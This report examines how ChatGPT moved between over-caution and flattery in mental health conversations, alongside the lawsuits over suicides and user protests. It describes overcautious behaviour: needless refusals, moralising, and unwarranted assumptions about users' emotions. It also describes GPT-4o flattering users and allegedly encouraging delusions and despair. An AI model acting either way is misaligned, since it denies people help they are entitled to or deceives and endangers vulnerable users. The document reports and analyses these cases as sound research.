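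OpenAI published replies from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant to the same questions. In one example, a user wants help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant starts by declining to help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. It gives the basic formulas, offers to use made-up numbers, and asks whether the question is about a game or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow, the arrow and the distance, then calculates that an arrow leaving at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance.

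Archery has nothing to do with mental health, so at least some of the over-caution must have come from other safety training. Another of OpenAI's examples is closer to the subject of the lawsuits. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they're "not broken", though they had never suggested they were. OpenAI admitted that the model could make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. Training a model to notice distress could plausibly produce this behavior, though OpenAI didn't say what caused it.

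GPT-5.2 Instant went on to answer the question about love at length, so counting refusals would not have revealed the problem. The new model still had some of the same problem, since its reply ended by assuring the user that this was "Not a personal failure". OpenAI chose the examples and gave no refusal rate for either model.

### The protest against safety routing

Users had complained before either admission. In late September 2025, paying customers noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they had not chosen. They couldn't turn this off and often couldn't tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model picker that had become "UI theater". The Decoder reported that users also identified a stricter model, "gpt-5-chat-safety", that was answering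 some of the messages.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching in the statement that Willison reproduced. He compared it to how ChatGPT already sent questions that needed more thought to a reasoning model, and said the aim was for every answer to follow the Model Spec. That explains why OpenAI wanted the router, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, since these users had deliberately picked a different model.

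According to The Decoder, some users found the newer models "neurotic", or like a therapist trying too hard to keep a distance. Neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or get through the day, reported more blocked content and overly cautious reactions to neutral statements.

Complaints like these can identify a fault accurately. Users were right, for example, that ChatGPT was switching models. But complaints can't show how common needless caution was, because people who get a sensible answer rarely post about it. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues searched news reports and Reddit for cases of chatbots refusing people who wanted mental health support. They found mostly bad experiences and warned that satisfactory ones often go unrecorded.

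Some #Keep4o protesters had lost a choice they were paying for, some disliked a colder tone, and some had received needless refusals. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) dates the start of the protest to 6–7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. That was almost three weeks before the Raines sued, so their suit can't be why people first found GPT-5 cold.

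Many protesters wanted the return of GPT-4o, the model the Raines blame for validating their son's despair. Someone who depends on a flattering model may find an honest reply cold, and their unhappiness, though real, doesn't establish that the reply was too cautious.

### The comparison nobody has made

To measure the change properly, a researcher would send the same harmless messages to versions of ChatGPT from before and after August 2025 and count how often each version refused, lectured or redirected the user. No published study is known to have done this. Without one, nobody can say how much more cautious ChatGPT became, let alone how much of the change came from the lawsuits.

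The test is also getting harder to run. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. Outside developers could still connect their own software directly to the models at the time, but a test run this way would miss ChatGPT's router and age settings, which caused many of the complaints.

The nearest substitute is *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compares GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with Ash, a mental health chatbot, using dangerous prompts rather than harmless ones. It found that all four responded appropriately nearly 100% of the time on simple safety tests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, so those tests can't show whether one version was more guarded than another.

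The versions did differ on another set of prompts about self-harm and suicide. GPT-5 included follow-up suggestions in 20% of its replies, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 90%. OpenAI later admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overly cautious, but given how often it suggested follow-ups, its caution probably didn't consist of ending conversations.

Outright refusal now seems rare in ordinary conversations about mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 such conversations, and only two, both made by Anthropic, refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Most of Opus 5's refusals concerned psychiatric medication or requests that seemed to come from clinicians. The count covers only empty refusals, so it excludes answers that lectured the user.

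### Refusing less is not the same as helping more

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026), the most detailed study of how refusal relates to safety, examined how eight models respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusal can itself be dangerous in these conversations, because the person is usually describing distress rather than asking for instructions.

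The researchers used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model answered every post in four conditions:

- the post alone;
- the post with a label describing its suicidal or self-harm content;
- the post with a protocol, developed with clinicians, for responding to people at risk;
- the post with both the label and the protocol.

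Another model then graded the replies. It recorded refusals, including replies that offered only a disclaimer or a referral. It also checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as inattention, stigma, false information and uncritical agreement.

When given only the post, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini refused 21–28% of the time, depending on the collection. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 10–19% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 3–7%. The other five models rarely refused. Faulty replies were much more common than refusals. On the Reddit posts, 18–64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model, mainly because they failed to take into account what the person had disclosed.

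Adding the label made the models that refused most more willing to engage, but it didn't make replies safer. On the Reddit posts, four models did significantly worse and none did significantly better:

| Model | Replies with a fault, post alone | Replies with a fault, post and label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

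Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its replies got worse. On the other two collections, Gemma gave false information more often when it had the label, including irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate, which is a kind of over-caution.

The protocol worked far better. Under it, the model should acknowledge the person's distress, check their immediate safety and help them find support, without treating every case as a crisis. With both the protocol and the label, only 2–3% of each model's replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. This result may overstate the protocol's benefit, because the same research group wrote it and adapted the list of faults. But the improvement is too large to dismiss, and it came from instructions that a developer could add without retraining the model.

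Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the refusals. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged those numbers separately for harmful and harmless requests, none about suicide, and took the difference. This "refusal direction" predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. When the researchers removed it, explicit refusals almost disappeared.

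The models may therefore be refusing suicidal people through the same mechanism that they use to refuse dangerous requests. But in a sample chosen to contain many refusals of Reddit posts, removing the mechanism raised the share of faulty replies from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% for Llama. A company that responded to complaints about over-caution by simply suppressing refusals could make its chatbot more dangerous.

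*PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian standards of mental health ethics, reports that models that refuse more often tend to get lower ethical scores, especially if they are specialised for mental health. A high refusal rate is therefore no better a sign of safety than a low one.

ChatGPT may behave quite differently from the models that Goel and colleagues tested. Their only OpenAI models were GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-20b, the second of which people can download and run themselves. They used single posts rather than long conversations, and had a model do the grading. They chose posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they could not measure how often a chatbot overreacts to a harmless remark.

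### How models say no

A refusal can also be worded too harshly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 replies, after checking its work against 100 replies that people had classified.

The models declined 77% of the requests. In 70% of those refusals they gave an ethical reason, which places the blame on the request. They cited their own rules in only 6%. They offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided an alternative in 39%.

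GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, but it usually apologised. Later OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.3 in March 2026, more often judge the request and suggest something else. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 they did so in only 0–4%. The lawsuits against OpenAI probably didn't cause this change, since Anthropic's models also almost stopped apologising.

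Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic and least disapproving, but about 40% of them still presented the user's request or intention as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude because people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed. The exact percentage is uncertain because the 200 prompts covered 14 subjects, and only a few were about self-harm.

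Li and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether newer models refuse harmless requests more or less often. They also didn't ask users how the refusals felt. But their results suggest that a chatbot could refuse exactly the right requests and still sound "preachy", the fault OpenAI admitted in GPT-5.2 Instant.

### Can an abrupt refusal hurt someone in distress?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that a chatbot's abrupt refusals can harm users, and call this "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They reason that a person who confides in a chatbot begins to feel safe with it. A safety rule then replaces its warm replies with a scripted warning, often when the person most needs support. The person may take this as rejection, feel ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone.

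The argument relies on an analogy with psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment. Ni and Yang acknowledge that a chatbot isn't a therapist, since it has no professional accountability and no agreed goals with the user. They offer a theory and a research agenda, not new data. Their one case is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted the conversation.

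They propose that a chatbot should acknowledge the feeling, explain its limits in plain words, and offer at least two safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Most of this seems sensible, but some of their sample lines, such as one about what is "safe for both of us", suggest that the chatbot has interests of its own. That could deepen the kind of attachment that several lawsuits blame for harm.

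In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Participants read descriptions of refusals and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), so a neutral score would be 4.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Users | 3.64 |
| Professionals | 4.07 |
| Short-term effect, both groups | 3.49 |
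| Long-term effect, both groups | 4.07 |

On average, people thought refusals did slight harm at first and neither harm nor good later. But the users disagreed strongly, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.92. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal. The descriptions came mostly from bad experiences that people had posted online, which may have lowered the scores. Because the survey took place in August 2025, it can't measure the effect of the safeguards OpenAI added that autumn.

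The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user had told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. He felt "infantilized" when it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. Another felt ashamed the first time a chatbot called a subject inappropriate. A professional warned that someone who is already hopeless may conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

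But one man who was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help later decided that it "did the right thing". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Referrals were less useful to others. One woman avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared for her privacy and worried police might come to her home.

These interviews make it plausible that abrupt refusals hurt some people, but they can't establish how many, or whether a refusal has ever led to a suicide. Several participants wanted the chatbot to ask what a person meant before deciding that they were in danger. This would be a practical remedy, because the student who feels hopeless about a chemistry exam could answer in one sentence.

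### Evidence that ChatGPT is still too lax

A chatbot can be too cautious with most users and not cautious enough with a few, like the hypothetical detector that raised thousands of false alarms and still missed people in crisis. A system that relies on spotting alarming words will also be cautious with the wrong people. It may react to the chemistry student but not to someone who cheerfully asks for a schedule to stop taking an essential medicine.

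ChatGPT for Teens is the strictest version OpenAI offers to the public, yet it failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Its faults included missed crisis referrals. OpenAI's own tests in August 2026 also found that its new default models broke the rules on self-harm more often in long simulated conversations than the model they replaced.

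Plaintiffs in the suits filed in 2026 allege similar failures, including that ChatGPT planned a woman's withdrawal from epilepsy medication, fed another woman's delusions about her husband and encouraged a gunman. These claims are unproven, and they are weaker evidence about ChatGPT today than the tests are, because the suits often concern models that OpenAI has since replaced. The shooting at Florida State University, for instance, took place in April 2025, before OpenAI introduced most of its safeguards.

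Some users complain that ChatGPT is too cautious. Others say it flatters people as much as ever, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

OpenAI therefore can't fix ChatGPT by making it stricter or looser with everyone. Making it stricter would annoy more people like the archer, and making it looser would put more people like the woman with epilepsy at risk.

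### What OpenAI loosened in 2026

OpenAI was already moving away from flat refusals when the Raines sued. It had trained GPT-5, released earlier that month, to favour "safe completion", in which the assistant withholds the dangerous part of an answer but helps with the rest. On 12 September 2025 it added this approach to the Model Spec. That same month, however, it started routing emotional messages to stricter models.

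OpenAI's announcements about ChatGPT's default models show when it promised to reduce caution:

| Date in 2026 | Default model | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone and clearer advice |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless refusals, caveats and moralising introductions |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More accuracy and personalisation, fewer emoji |
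| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Replies that are easier to read and less often too long |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | For Sol, more reliable facts and more focused answers |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Answers that combine text with visuals and interactive tools |

OpenAI promised fewer refusals and warnings only with the March update. It said that the update "directly reflects user feedback", which suggests that complaints had some effect. The January and February updates may have softened the tone, but OpenAI didn't mention refusals in either.

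The later announcements concern other things. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the May changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more. Hall's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* says a later version of GPT-5.5 Instant was supposed to be "much more fun to talk to" and better at understanding the intent behind a question. A model that understands intent better should misjudge fewer harmless questions, though OpenAI didn't promise that. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) emphasises facts and focus.

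OpenAI may have stopped promising fewer refusals because the March update solved most of the problem, or because it had other priorities. Without refusal rates for each model, outsiders can't tell which.

OpenAI also still lets ChatGPT switch models "for safety purposes", although on 14 September 2026 it stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from the fast model to a reasoning model. Turley had compared the safety router to that kind of switching.

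## How slowly do courts respond compared with users?

OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT one day after removing it in August 2025, because paying users objected. The Raines sued over the same model later that month. Fifteen months later, no court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT counts as a product, let alone whether GPT-4o was defective.

This gap matters because users mostly complain that a chatbot is annoying, cold or preachy, while the lawsuits concern rare and severe harm. A developer that hears about coldness within hours and about deaths only months later could overcorrect in both directions. But it can look for both kinds of fault sooner by testing its models before release and monitoring them afterwards.

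### The delays

Each delay below runs from the event in the first column.

| Event | Response | Date of response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer dies, February 2024 | His mother sues | October 2024 | about 8 months |
| Sewell Setzer dies | Judge makes the first major ruling | 20 May 2025 | about 15 months |
| Sewell Setzer dies | Court filing discloses a settlement | 7 January 2026 | about 22 months |
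| Adam Raine dies, 11 April 2025 | His parents sue | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Adam Raine dies | Judge orders coordination | 30 January 2026 | 294 days |
| Adam Raine dies | Judge approves the plaintiffs' lawyers | reported 4 August 2026 | 480 days |
| Adam Raine dies | No trial date known | 1 December 2026 | 599 days so far |
| OpenAI finishes releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025 | Staff edit the system prompt | 27 April 2025 | 2 days |
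| OpenAI finishes releasing the update | OpenAI restores the previous version | 29 April 2025 | about 4 days |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | Sam Altman promises its return | 8 August 2025 | 1 day |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o | All paying users have it back by default | 12 August 2025 | 5 days |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted that OpenAI published its post on safeguards the day the Raines sued. The courts had no part in the 137 days between their son's death and the suit. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, work out what happened and hire lawyers, who then have to write a complaint.

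Reaching court can take longer for families abroad. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. Lebanese investigators examined the boy's devices, and the family heard nothing for three months, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Habib sued OpenAI in October, about six months after the death.

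Cases move slowly once they are in court. Garcia got her first major ruling about seven months after suing, and she settled without a trial after more than 14 months. The Raines have spent much of their time waiting for the court to coordinate their case with others. Under the coordination order from the Superior Court of California, neither side could file discovery motions or argue over whether the complaints were legally adequate until a trial judge took over. The order put the Raines, who had sued first, on the same timetable as plaintiffs who sued as late as January 2026.

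Six months later the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. He warned that he would restructure the team if the lawyers failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the proceeding had grown from 12 suits to 33. The coordination, which the Raines opposed, has so far delayed their case, but it may save time eventually because one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could apply to all the suits.

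The social media suits give a rough idea of how long a verdict could take. The lead case in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) has a 2022 case number. The judge ruled on the companies' first challenge in October 2023, and the first verdict came in March 2026, more than three years after the lead case began. If the ChatGPT suits take as long, counting from August 2025, their first verdict will come between late 2028 and late 2029, before any appeal, and it would settle only one case. The Los Angeles judge has nearly 3,000 cases and has scheduled another round of trials for March 2027, drawn from three of them, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

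The ChatGPT suits could move faster because there are far fewer of them, and a settlement could end a case sooner. OpenAI doesn't seem to expect quick resolutions, and warned in February 2026 that court processes "can be lengthy".

### Why OpenAI could answer users so quickly

OpenAI collects feedback from users all the time. Before it releases an update, it gives the new model to a small number of people and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and how they use ChatGPT. After releasing an update in April 2025, OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days before deciding that something was wrong.

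These measures had already misled the company once that month, because the people in the small trial liked the flattering model. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A person may enjoy flattery for an afternoon and tire of it within a week, so the same users can give a company opposite feedback depending on when it asks.

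The August complaints were about the loss of a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, with no transition period, and moved old conversations to the new model (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). One Reddit user had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance". Another, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, said it had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

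Altman replied on Reddit the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

Some users also cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). When OpenAI (2026) later explained its decision to reinstate GPT-4o, it said that some Plus and Pro users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, but it didn't mention cancellations. The company probably took them into account, because a cancellation costs it money immediately. But OpenAI hasn't published how many people cancelled, so outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the decision.

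Both of these quick responses restored a model that OpenAI already had. Users wait much longer when a complaint requires new training. Altman acknowledged on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT had become too restrictive. In late January 2026 OpenAI said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals", and on 3 March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which was meant to reduce them. That was 140 days after Altman's post, three days longer than the Raines took to sue. Users' complaints also sometimes fail, as when OpenAI kept its safety router despite the protest of September 2025.

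### When the model has gone before the trial

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after the judge agreed to coordinate the suits and almost six months before the court approved the plaintiffs' lawyers. Business customers could still use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI's main reason for retiring GPT-4o was low usage, as Altman had said it would be. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the company thought that newer models now offered enough warmth and customisation. But that percentage understates the demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o after August 2025, and most people use ChatGPT for free. Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, but users got 15 days.

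OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT complicates the suits, which the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes as arising from that model. A judge can't usefully order OpenAI to retrain a model it has already withdrawn. The families can still win damages, though, and a ruling against a feature such as persistent memory could affect later models that share it. The conversations still exist as evidence, and OpenAI left GPT-4o available to outside developers when it retired the model, so expert witnesses may have been able to test it.

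Newer suits can be out of date in the same way. Mathias Habib's father alleges that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor to his son and romanticised death. He also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after his son expressed suicidal thoughts in late March 2026. OpenAI disputes liability in the coordinated suits.

By then, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT, and the default model was GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had trained to refuse and moralise less. It isn't clear from the news reports which model the boy used, so his case can't show that loosening ChatGPT did any harm. If he used the default, his father sued five months after OpenAI had replaced it.

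### What complaints and lawsuits reveal

User complaints reveal common faults better than lawsuits do. A company with a billion users can find out within a day that people dislike a model's tone, and can compare two versions before choosing one. Thirty-three coordinated suits can't show how often ChatGPT fails, because families sue only after the worst outcomes and lawyers choose which cases to take.

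User ratings are a poor guide to rare harm, because people who died cannot complain, and someone whose delusion ChatGPT is encouraging may be delighted and give each reply a thumbs-up. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so in these conversations the ratings may reward the replies that do damage.

A small trial would probably miss the harm even without this bias. Suppose OpenAI tests an update on 100,000 people for a week. By its own estimate, 0.15% of users, or 150 people, would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the update doubled the share of those 150 who get a dangerous reply, from 1% to 2%, the expected number would rise from 1.5 people to 3, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Staff would immediately notice if the update also raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 60% to 65%. The rates of dangerous replies and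 thumbs-up ratings are invented, but real trials have the same problem.

A lawsuit can cover months of a person's conversations and connect them with what happened afterwards, while a rating covers only one reply. The details in a lawsuit still need to be checked against the full transcript. Habib says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. That count is weak evidence by itself, since both words are normal in a discussion of Greek philosophy, and ChatGPT's replies when the boy mentioned suicide matter much more.

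Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish. In March 2026 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give newspapers and authors parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text, so the plaintiffs can see how the product behaved without it.

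A similar order in the ChatGPT suits could give experts a large sample of conversations from early 2025. They could use it to estimate how often GPT-4o gave dangerous replies to distressed users, which the plaintiffs' own chats can't show. The order would also expose the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case, so a judge would have to limit who could read them and have names removed.

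### How a late signal can cause overshoot

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference in speed could matter. Suppose a developer can set its chatbot's warmth from 0 (cold and guarded) to 10 (flattering and clingy), and the best setting is 5.

At the end of each quarter, the developer adds 1 point to the chatbot's warmth setting because users give higher ratings to a slightly warmer chatbot. It then subtracts points for harm, but it learns about harm only from lawsuits, which arrive two quarters late. If the setting was 7 two quarters ago, it was 2 points too warm, so the developer subtracts 2 points now.

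| Quarter | Warmth | Added for ratings | Subtracted for harm two quarters earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The mistake is clearest in quarter 7, when the chatbot is at the best setting but the developer makes it colder because suits about quarter 5 are still arriving. By quarter 9 the setting has fallen to 2. No new suits arrive, so the developer raises it again in response to ratings. It passes 5 after quarter 12, and another cycle starts. If the developer had learned of the harm in the same quarter, the setting would have risen to 6 and stayed there.

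The two-quarter delay is close to the time Garcia and the Raines took to sue. A developer that waited for verdicts would stay in the harmful range much longer and could end up correcting a fault it had fixed years before.

ChatGPT's recent history only partly fits this example. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, as expected from the example, but GPT-5.2 Instant was sometimes overly cautious. A single scale is too simple because a chatbot can be affectionate and still refuse too much.

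Users don't always ask for more warmth. In April 2025, their complaints helped OpenAI notice that GPT-4o was flattering them. Users are probably good at catching flattery obvious enough to irritate them, and much worse at catching the milder kind they enjoy.

### Testing instead of waiting

The example also assumes that the developer learns only from ratings and lawsuits, whereas OpenAI has other sources. Its launch process for the April 2025 update included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding one. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and to let volunteers try some models early.

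In February 2026 OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. With these tests, staff can find in days what a family might need months to discover, without anyone being hurt first. But staff test for the faults they already have in mind, and a lawsuit can bring up one they never considered.

Monitoring real conversations can also give an early warning. If the Raines' figures are right, OpenAI's software was flagging their son's messages for self-harm in December 2024, eight months before they sued. If so, the company already had the information but took a long time to act on it.

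OpenAI also had a warning in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. It released the model anyway after a trial with real users gave reassuring results. OpenAI had relied on the same kind of evidence when it decided to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o.
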